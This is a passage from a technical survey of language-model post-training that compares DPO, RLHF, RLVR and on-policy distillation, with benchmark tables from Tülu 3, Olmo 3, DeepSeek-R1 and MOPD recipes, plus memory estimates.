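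Newer results are more favourable. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and GRPO. They trained separate models for maths, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored them. The table shows accuracy on the maths benchmark Math500 and scores on two chat benchmarks:

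| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, pairs fixed at the start | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally on maths, and each scored higher on one chat benchmark. Once both methods trained on new answers and new scores, the choice of loss function mattered little. In maths, updating the sampling model only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, so the answers needed to be recent but not strictly on-policy. In chat, the same interval made training unstable.

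This comparison gave the online runs more labels, since the program or reward model scored each new batch. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, removed that advantage. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label a fixed set of pairs, then trained offline DPO on those pairs. For iterated DPO, they trained a second reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model as the policy, and used only this second model to label new answers. Iterated DPO therefore got all its information about the first model's preferences from the original labels.

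With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, three rounds of iterated DPO won 72.7% of comparisons, against 63.3% for offline DPO. These figures average the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's chosen answers, as scored by the original judge. The three rounds took 2.67 hours of training, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO. After two rounds, iterated DPO was still slightly behind offline DPO, so a team that stops early could spend more training time and get a worse model.

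The advantage also depends on clean labels. Zhang and colleagues flipped some labels at random and repeated the test. Their method, DP3O, also trains a reward model on the pairs but samples no new answers. It runs DPO on the original pairs, replacing each label with a blend of the label and the reward model's predicted probability.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterated DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
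| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

When 45% of the labels are wrong, the reward model learns little about real preferences, and each round of iterated DPO trains the policy further on the reward model's mistakes. Real labellers usually disagree less than this. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is closer to the middle row, where iterated DPO still did better than offline DPO but worse than DP3O.

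Online training brings back the need for a reward model and a system for generating answers during training, which DPO was meant to avoid, although it needs no value network. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that online DPO uses less memory than GRPO because it trains on two answers per prompt rather than a whole group. If the sampling model is updated less often, separate machines can also generate answers in parallel with training. But they saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, and online training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. The chat model also learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher.

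### Why sampling and a reward model help

One explanation for the difference is that DPO's pairs are fixed while the policy changes, so the policy eventually writes answers unlike any in the pairs. Xu and colleagues tested this by taking a policy trained on general instructions and training it further on a safety preference dataset. After DPO, 55.4% of its answers were safe. Adding a round of SFT on the dataset's safe answers before DPO, which brought the policy closer to the pairs, raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra SFT because it trained on the policy's own answers.

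*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes the same weakness in a narrow task, writing sound settings in a strict format. DPO often broke the format when the KL constraint was weak, while GRPO followed it in every test answer, even with no KL penalty. GRPO's reward fell whenever a sampled answer broke the format, but DPO got no signal about such answers unless they appeared in its preference pairs.

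*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) attributes the benefit of on-policy sampling to "mode-seeking" objectives, which concentrate probability on some good answers instead of spreading it over all of them. It says that training against bad answers has the same effect. According to a summary by Ivison and colleagues, both matter most when the best answers are far from what the starting model usually writes. That may be why fixed pairs worked reasonably well for Reddit summaries, which the SFT model could already write, but badly for programming contests.

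Coverage doesn't explain all the evidence. DPO's lead over PPO grew when Rafailov's team tested both on news articles instead of Reddit posts, where a lack of coverage should have hurt DPO. However, that PPO run may have been poorly tuned, and the switch to news articles tested new prompts rather than new kinds of answer.

A reward model can also score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled, so RLHF can train on many more prompts than DPO. When Ivison and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, PPO raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. But adding maths and coding prompts to a general mixture slightly lowered the overall average, and with a Llama 3 model the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9. PPO's 0.7-point lead didn't come from extra prompts, because both methods used the same prompts in that comparison.

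The third explanation is that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one, just as more people can recognise a good joke than write one. A reward model only has to learn to judge, whereas DPO has to encode that judgement in the probabilities of whole answers. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes this idea of a "generation-verification gap" to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). The gap could explain why new samples scored by a reward model help, even though they contain no information about human preferences beyond the original labels. The reward model may extract a simpler rule from the labels than DPO does, and the samples then pass that rule on to the policy.

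Zhang and colleagues found direct support for this. Their reward model predicted the judge's preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, although both started from the same network and trained on the same pairs. It was also better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new answers. When the researchers randomly flipped labels, DPO could memorise them all but the reward model could not, which suggests that DPO has more freedom to fit noise in the data.

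DP3O helps separate the explanations because it uses a reward model but no new samples. On clean labels it gained 4.7 points over DPO, half of iterated DPO's gain. The paper describes DP3O and iterated DPO as performing comparably, but iterated DPO scored 4.7 points higher, most likely because it uses new samples. These results come from one small model and a simulated judge, so the even split between the effects of the reward model and new samples may not hold elsewhere.

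A reward model that is better at judging answers doesn't necessarily produce a policy that writes better ones. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the gain from picking the best of 16 answers rose from 5.8 points to 10.3. But after PPO training, the larger reward model improved the policy's average score by only 0.6 points.

### When the two methods share an optimum

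Rafailov's proof that DPO and RLHF have the same solution leaves out the limits of real networks and datasets. Shi and colleagues add these one at a time. They first assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, with preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The outcome then depends on what the networks can represent:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
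|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either may win |

A weak reward model hurts RLHF because the policy inherits its errors, while DPO never uses it. A limited policy hurts DPO for a less obvious reason, which an invented example can show. Suppose a model can answer in a plain, friendly or gushing tone, with true rewards of 0, 2 and −8. Training can only turn the warmth up or down: raising it by t adds t to the friendly answer's logit and 2t to the gushing one's. With β = 1, the results are:

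| Policy | Plain | Friendly | Gushing | Average reward | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Best policy without the restriction | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| RLHF | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| DPO, pairs from the reference model | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| DPO, pairs from the current policy | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.99 |

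Only about 2% of the fixed pairs contain a gushing answer, so DPO mostly fits the comparison between plain and friendly answers and makes the model too warm. The model ends with a lower score on the RLHF objective (last column) than the one it started from. In RLHF, gushing answers lower the objective in proportion to how often the policy writes them. Sampling the pairs from the current policy, known as online DPO, gives DPO more pairs with gushing answers and closes about 90% of the gap here. But Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO ends no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to help it.

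With limited data, DPO and RLHF can differ even if both networks are powerful enough. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which the reward depends on only k of an answer's d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to roughly k log d / n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants. The task is artificial, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't explicitly favor sparse rewards, so the result shows that a large gap is possible but doesn't establish that it is typical.

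Another mismatch arises when a pair has only one label, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one grows. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the best policy for the true reward therefore doesn't minimise that loss. Xu proves that every PPO solution does minimise it, but that proof concerns a reward model fitted to the same labels, which can exaggerate the difference between the two answers in the same way.

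Comparisons are always limited in practice, and the capacity assumptions probably fail too, though it is hard to tell which failure matters more in a given run. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and 175-billion-parameter policy as a capacity mismatch, and too weak a reward model would favour DPO. But most of the experiments favour sampling and a separate reward model, which suggests that limited data and coverage usually matter more.

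### Which pairs to label

A team that collects new labels also has to choose which answers to compare. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that comparisons reveal only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A pair of equally good answers therefore provides little information about quality.

The common rule is to sample several answers to each prompt and pair the best with the worst. Lanchantin and colleagues did this for chat. For maths, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped any prompt whose answers were all correct or all wrong. Training on every pair of correct and incorrect answers instead of just one pair made no substantial difference, so the number of pairs per prompt seems less important than having recent answers.

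PILAF, the sampling scheme that Shi and colleagues tested, chooses pairs of answers to make online DPO's updates resemble RLHF's. Some pairs contain two ordinary samples from the policy. In the others, one answer comes from a version of the policy that is further from the reference model, and the other from a version that is closer to it. With β = 0.1, these versions multiply each answer's log-ratio by 1.1 and 0.9 respectively before rescaling. The resemblance holds only while the implicit reward is close to the true one, and it can break down when rewards are large or the policy fits them badly.

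Human labels are expensive, so a team may prefer to use them on answers from the current policy and reuse older pairs for the rest of the data. But Pan and colleagues found that DPO depends mostly on the quality of the chosen answers. Sampling from the policy is therefore of limited use if none of its answers are good, and a better answer from a person or a stronger model may then help more than another comparison between two poor ones.

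## Which combinations developers use

SFT, DPO and RLHF each start from one model and produce another, so developers can run them in sequence. SFT nearly always comes first. The later steps, and how often developers repeat them, have changed several times since 2022.

### Why SFT comes first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the policy already writes. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples eight answers per group, all eight are wrong in 99% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. At a success rate of one in ten, 57% of groups contain a correct answer. SFT can raise the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten because it supplies correct answers, so the policy doesn't have to find them by sampling. SFT also teaches the model to end its answer and to put the result where a program can find it.

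The best-known exception is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), DeepSeek ran GRPO directly on the base model with no SFT. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to produce reasoning examples for its main model, R1, whose training began with SFT.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI also trained models by reinforcement learning directly from the base model in *Olmo 3*, to study how pretraining data affect the result. They had deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in a late phase of pretraining. Such text teaches some of what SFT teaches, so the models got part of that training even without an SFT stage.

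### Repeated rounds and rejection sampling

For InstructGPT, OpenAI ran SFT, reward-model training and PPO in turn. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta repeated the reinforcement-learning part over several rounds. In each round, it used rejection sampling and then PPO, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

Llama 3 (2024) did without PPO. Lambert and Timbers list these steps for each of its six rounds:

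1. Train a reward model.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt.
3. Keep the answers that the reward model scores highest.
4. Run SFT on the answers kept.
5. Run DPO.

The best models from one round supplied the starting point for the next.

Steps 2 to 4 are rejection sampling. Suppose the reward model scores four answers 1.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6. Rejection sampling trains on the first with a weight of 1 and discards the others, whereas GRPO would also make the last two less likely. Rejection sampling therefore lacks negative feedback, which DPO supplies at the end of the round. Its advantages are that developers need only ordinary SFT code and can generate all the answers before training starts.

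Each round replaces the samples, which become outdated as the policy changes. Llama 3's recipe used fairly recent samples, a reward model and negative feedback, without updating the policy while it generated answers. Errors in the reward model still affect the result, because its scores determine which answers the policy is trained to imitate.

### Tülu 3: SFT, DPO, then checked answers

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published a complete recipe for Llama 3.1 base models, including the data and code:

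| Stage | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with answers | Teach a broad set of skills |
| DPO | 271,409 pairs for the 8B model, 334,302 for the 70B | Improve chat and other skills through comparisons |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | 29,946 prompts | Improve maths and precise instruction-following |

These sizes differ from the round figures in Lambert's later textbook, which gives about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts for the last stage.

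Most of Tülu's preference labels came from GPT-4o. For each prompt, four models from a pool wrote answers, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Some pairs included an answer from Tülu's own SFT model, and this worked better than using only other models' answers. Adding new prompts helped more than adding new pairs for old prompts. 383,000 pairs made from 64,000 prompts worked about as well as 64,000 pairs.

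The team used a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length. In a test on UltraFeedback, the SFT model averaged 55.7 before preference training. The variant's best run averaged 57.3, compared with 55.5 for PPO, 55.2 for ordinary DPO and 52.9 for SimPO. The team listed six settings for the variant, with scores from 46.8 to 57.3, but only one for ordinary DPO, so some of the variant's lead may come from the extra tuning.

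### RLVR step by step

RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program:

1. Take a prompt with a known answer, such as a maths problem, or with a checkable constraint, such as "write exactly three paragraphs".
2. Let the policy write an answer, including its working.
3. Have the program extract the final result and compare it with the known answer, or test the constraint.
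4. Give a fixed reward if the check succeeds and zero if it fails.
5. Turn the rewards into advantages and update the policy with PPO or GRPO.

Lambert and colleagues set the reward at 10, kept the KL penalty, and gave −10 to any answer that reached the length limit without ending. Their prompts came from two maths datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and a set of instructions with checkable constraints. They used PPO and started its value network from a reward model, so they still had to train a reward model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 followed the same recipe but switched to GRPO and no longer needed a reward model.

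When a program scores an answer by checking a number, tone and length don't affect the reward. The working doesn't either, so a correct result from faulty reasoning gets the full reward.

### What each stage added to Tülu 3

The table gives the scores after each stage for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Higher is better on every row.

| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR |
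|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA, factual recall | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| BigBenchHard, reasoning | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| MATH, competition maths | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
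| GSM8K, school maths | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval, coding | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| HumanEval+, coding | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Safety, six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

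DPO raised the average score by about four points at both model sizes. AlpacaEval accounts for 43% of that rise in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one. Maths and truthfulness scores also improved, but safety scores fell by more than five points.

RLVR added little to Tülu 3's average benchmark score. For the 8B model, its gains were mostly on the benchmarks it targeted: 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval. For the 405B model, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3. RLVR was a short final stage in Tülu 3, with fewer than 30,000 prompts, but developers soon ran it at a much larger scale.

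### DeepSeek-R1: alternating SFT and reinforcement learning

R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Lambert describes four stages after R1-Zero:

1. SFT on heavily filtered reasoning samples from R1-Zero gives the base model a consistent way of reasoning.
2. RLVR on reasoning problems continues until benchmark scores level off.
3. Rejection sampling from that model supplies most of a new SFT dataset of about 800,000 samples, roughly three-quarters reasoning and one-quarter general requests.
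4. A final round of reinforcement learning combines checked problems with reward models for general preferences.

SFT serves a different purpose in R1 than in InstructGPT, because R1's reasoning demonstrations came from models that had already learned to find solutions through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then used SFT to train R1 on the best of those solutions, mixed with general data. It also trained smaller models on R1's answers. Alibaba trained its larger Qwen 3 models in a similar way to R1.

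### Olmo 3: DPO in a reasoning model

Ettinger and colleagues adapted the Tülu 3 training sequence to reasoning. They built Think models, which reason at length, and Instruct models, which answer directly. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters.

| Recipe | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement-learning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 271,409 | 29,946 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 104,869 |
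| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 |

The SFT and reinforcement-learning datasets grew between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but the preference dataset did not. The team tuned the amount of preference data because more pairs did not always help.

Most open reasoning models of the time had skipped preference training, but Ettinger and colleagues used DPO to improve reasoning rather than to match people's preferences. For each prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer, with no judge. An early 7B model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9, while further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 64.5.

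This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that SFT on the chosen answers nearly matched DPO on a chat benchmark. The results probably differ because Olmo started from an SFT model that had already trained on over two million examples, many with reasoning written by strong models. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the new chosen answers were weaker than those examples, so the model could still learn only from the contrast with worse answers. This is a conjecture, and the larger Qwen model averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the model that failed to learn from its answers.

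The team also tested whether DPO was worth keeping before RLVR. These are single runs of the 7B Think model:

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025, maths | LiveCodeBench, coding | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Using SFT, DPO and RLVR together gave the best average. RLVR added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 after SFT, so these averages don't support the report's claim that reinforcement learning brings greater improvements after DPO. Adding DPO still helped because most of its own gain remained after RLVR.

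### What changed in Olmo's reinforcement learning

Olmo's version of GRPO omits the KL penalty, so it needs no reference model. The team found that this did not cause over-optimisation or make training unstable. They also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it. If four are correct, each one's advantage is 0.5 without the division and 1 with it.

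For general chat, where rewards were not strictly verifiable, a Qwen 3 model scored each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer. Chat made up 20% of the Think prompts and 29% of the Instruct prompts. When the team trained a 7B model on precise instructions alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. Training on the full mixture, which included chat, avoided this drop.

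The next table shows selected scores for the 32-billion-parameter models. The team trained Think for 750 steps of reinforcement learning and later extended the run to 2,300.

| Benchmark | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think RL, 750 steps | Think RL, 2,300 steps | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
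| IFBench, new kinds of constraint | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Reinforcement learning contributed far more here than in Tülu 3, above all to maths in the Instruct model. It also reduced DPO's gains in chat and factual recall, though the Instruct model kept part of both. The Think model lost its whole gain in factual recall within 750 steps, and by step 2,300 its AlpacaEval score had returned exactly to its level after SFT, even though a judge scored chat answers during training. A team that adds DPO to improve chat therefore has to test whether the improvement remains after reinforcement learning.

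### Specialist teachers and on-policy distillation

During 2026, several developers stopped training all skills in one long sequence. They now train a specialist model for each domain and combine the specialists through multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Lambert and Timbers give three reasons. Reinforcement learning had become expensive, and running it on many domains at once eventually improved some skills while weakening others. Specialists are cheap to train, and separate teams can build them in parallel. Researchers had also learned more about making on-policy distillation work.

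Attempts also take much longer in some domains than in others. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces measurements from Microsoft AI in which a typical attempt took 93 minutes for a software-engineering task and 2 minutes for an instruction-following task.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the method that Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2-Flash model:

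1. Run SFT on data from every domain.
2. Copy the SFT model once per domain and train each copy by reinforcement learning on that domain. These copies become the teachers and stay frozen from then on.
3. Take the original SFT model as the student and let it answer a prompt.
4. Have the teacher for that prompt's domain read the student's answer and give its own probability for each token.
5. Update the student so that its token probabilities move towards the teacher's.

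The loss is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher at each position, averaged over answers that the student wrote. In one implementation, each sampled token gets the advantage

Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where π_T is the teacher and π the student. Suppose the student has written "It is" in answer to the question about the sky:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage if sampled |
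|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.56 |
| grey | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.36 |
| green | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 |

RLVR gives one reward for the whole answer, but here the student gets a signal at every token. As in RLVR, the student learns from its own answers, including the mistakes in them. SFT on the teachers' answers would also give a signal at every token, but only for text that the teachers wrote.

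The other implementation compares the two models on the teacher's k most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one. Each token adds a term, π log(π/π_T), that is lowest when the student's probability π is 1/e (37%) of the teacher's probability π_T. The student could then lower its loss by moving probability to tokens outside the list. Adding π_T − π to each term puts the minimum at π = π_T.

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining skills, using a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of the teachers' improvement that the combined model kept, averaged over maths, instruction-following and software engineering:

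| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SFT model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist teachers | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
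| SFT on the teachers' answers | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
| Combining the teachers' weights, better of two ways | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
| MOPD | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 0.94 |

MOPD kept the largest share, but it beat joint reinforcement learning by only 0.2 points in maths, 1.1 in instruction-following and 1.6 in software engineering. It learned from far fewer samples, reaching the teachers' level in instruction-following after about 25,000, while joint training needed at least 150,000. MOPD's count seems to leave out the samples used to train the teachers. The stronger argument for MOPD may be that a failed run in one domain doesn't disturb the others.

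At full scale, MiMo-V2-Flash scored higher than its teachers on five of seven benchmarks and 0.8 and 2.2 points lower on the other two. A student model can outscore a specialist teacher because it also learns from the other teachers, though differences this small may be due to chance.

The teacher and student must also be similar. Ma and colleagues found that training was most stable when the teachers came from the student's own SFT model, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that training is sensitive to a mismatch. One remedy in the survey, Δ-MOPD, takes the change that reinforcement learning made to a teacher's logits and adds it to the student's starting logits, so the student learns the change instead of copying the whole teacher. Choosing the teacher is also difficult. *MOPD-Router* (2026) reports that most developers assign a teacher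 to each prompt by its domain label, which is awkward when a prompt spans two domains.

### The recipes of 2026

| Model | Route to the final model |
|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (January) | SFT, specialist teachers, MOPD |
| Kimi K2.5 (January) | SFT on text, then reinforcement learning on text and images together |
| GLM-5 (February) | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use, with distillation |
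| DeepSeek V4 (April) | More than ten specialists, MOPD |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) | SFT, then two rounds of MOPD with more than ten teachers |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June) | Three specialist reinforcement-learning runs, SFT on their reasoning, final reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Nine specialists, MOPD |

Accounts of GLM-5 differ. Lambert and Timbers say it was trained with staged reinforcement learning and distillation across the stages, while Lambert's textbook and *MOPD-Router* list it as using MOPD. In the textbook's account, MOPD comes after the three stages, where it could restore skills that the later stages had weakened. Ma and colleagues saw this weakening when they trained one domain after another.

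Microsoft AI combined the specialist models for MAI-Thinking-1 by SFT on their written reasoning. DeepSeek used a similar method with six specialists for V3.2 in December 2025, before it moved to MOPD. Ma and colleagues found that SFT on the teachers' answers did worse than MOPD, but they didn't follow the SFT with further reinforcement learning. V3.2 and MAI-Thinking-1 both had that extra training, so the comparison doesn't show that their method is worse.

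RLVR and on-policy distillation can now join the summary table at the start of the report:

| Method | One training record | Who wrote the text trained on | The update | Models in memory | Left at the end | Behaviour it tends to produce | Commonest failure | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | Prompt and a way to check the answer | The policy, during training | Make answers that pass the check likelier than those that fail | 1 to 3: policy; reference model if there is a KL penalty; value network with PPO | A model | Tends to solve more problems of the kinds checked | Skills that no check covers can decline | After SFT or DPO |
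| On-policy distillation | Prompt and a choice of teacher | The student, during training | Move each token's probability towards the teacher's | 2 or more: student and teachers, which can run on separate machines | A model | Tends towards each teacher's behaviour in its domain | Unstable training when teacher and student differ too much | Last, after the teachers' reinforcement learning |

### Where DPO and human preferences remain

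Olmo 3 is the most recent of these recipes with a documented DPO stage. None of the 2026 stage lists in Lambert and Timbers includes one, but this doesn't prove that developers have dropped DPO, because the lists are short and may omit stages. Xiaomi also trained the MiMo teachers with what Lambert and Timbers call older-style recipes, which may include preference training. OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, which includes DPO, no longer accepts new users.

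Developers still use preference rewards, but mainly for requests whose responses no program can check. R1's last stage used reward models for general preferences, and Olmo 3 used a model as a judge. Lambert says that current reinforcement learning relies heavily on language models to grade such tasks. A grader that follows written criteria needs no new human comparisons, so human preference labels are no longer as central as they were in InstructGPT. But OpenAI still used a reward based on users' ratings in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

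Closed developers publish much less. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that developers had not released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Lambert writes in his textbook that the leading versions of ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but that their developers have not released full details. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many rounds these developers run, how much of the preference data comes from people, or whether they use DPO. In his slides, Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those trained with MOPD, but he doesn't cite a disclosure by OpenAI.

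Undisclosed post-training also takes a growing share of computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in an estimate that Lambert reproduces, puts post-training at 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and projects 55% in late 2026. It projects that pretraining will fall from 67% to 7% over the same period.

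## Choosing a method from the data and budget at hand

A team that trains a model for one job rarely needs a recipe as long as Olmo 3's. Its choice of method depends mostly on what feedback it can get and whether it can have the model generate answers during training. The table lists the questions a team should ask, in order.

| Question | If yes | If no | What would overturn the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
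| Can someone write good answers? | SFT on those answers | SFT on the better answer of each comparison | People like the starting model's own answers as much as the written ones |
| Can someone tell better answers from worse? | DPO after SFT | Stay with SFT | SFT on the chosen answers alone does as well |
| Can a program check the answer? | RLVR after SFT | Rely on people or a reward model | Nearly every attempt fails the check, so the model needs more SFT first |
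| Can the team afford to sample answers during training? | RLHF and online DPO become options | DPO on fixed pairs | The reward model misjudges the policy's current answers |

A team that can write answers and compare them should use both kinds of data. A team with a checking program still needs comparisons for tone and anything else the program can't test. Reinforcement learning against the program (RLVR) also requires sampling answers during training. A team without the budget for this can use rejection sampling, or pair correct answers with incorrect ones for DPO.

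### Memory

The number of models overstates the difference in memory between SFT and DPO. In a common setup, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes, for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages, while a frozen parameter takes 2. If every network has 8 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory, excluding intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
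| SFT | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO, reference scores computed in advance | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| RLHF with GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, value network | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |

DPO's second model adds only an eighth to its memory use, whereas PPO needs more than twice as much memory as SFT because it trains two networks. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) measured memory use on eight GPUs and found that PPO used 41.4 GB per GPU, while a variant that trains only one of its three models used 27.5 GB. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) excludes full-parameter PPO from its experiments because of the "extreme cost".

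Many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The frozen weights then take up most of the memory. Switching off the added matrices turns the policy back into the starting model, so DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model to use as its reference.

### Computing

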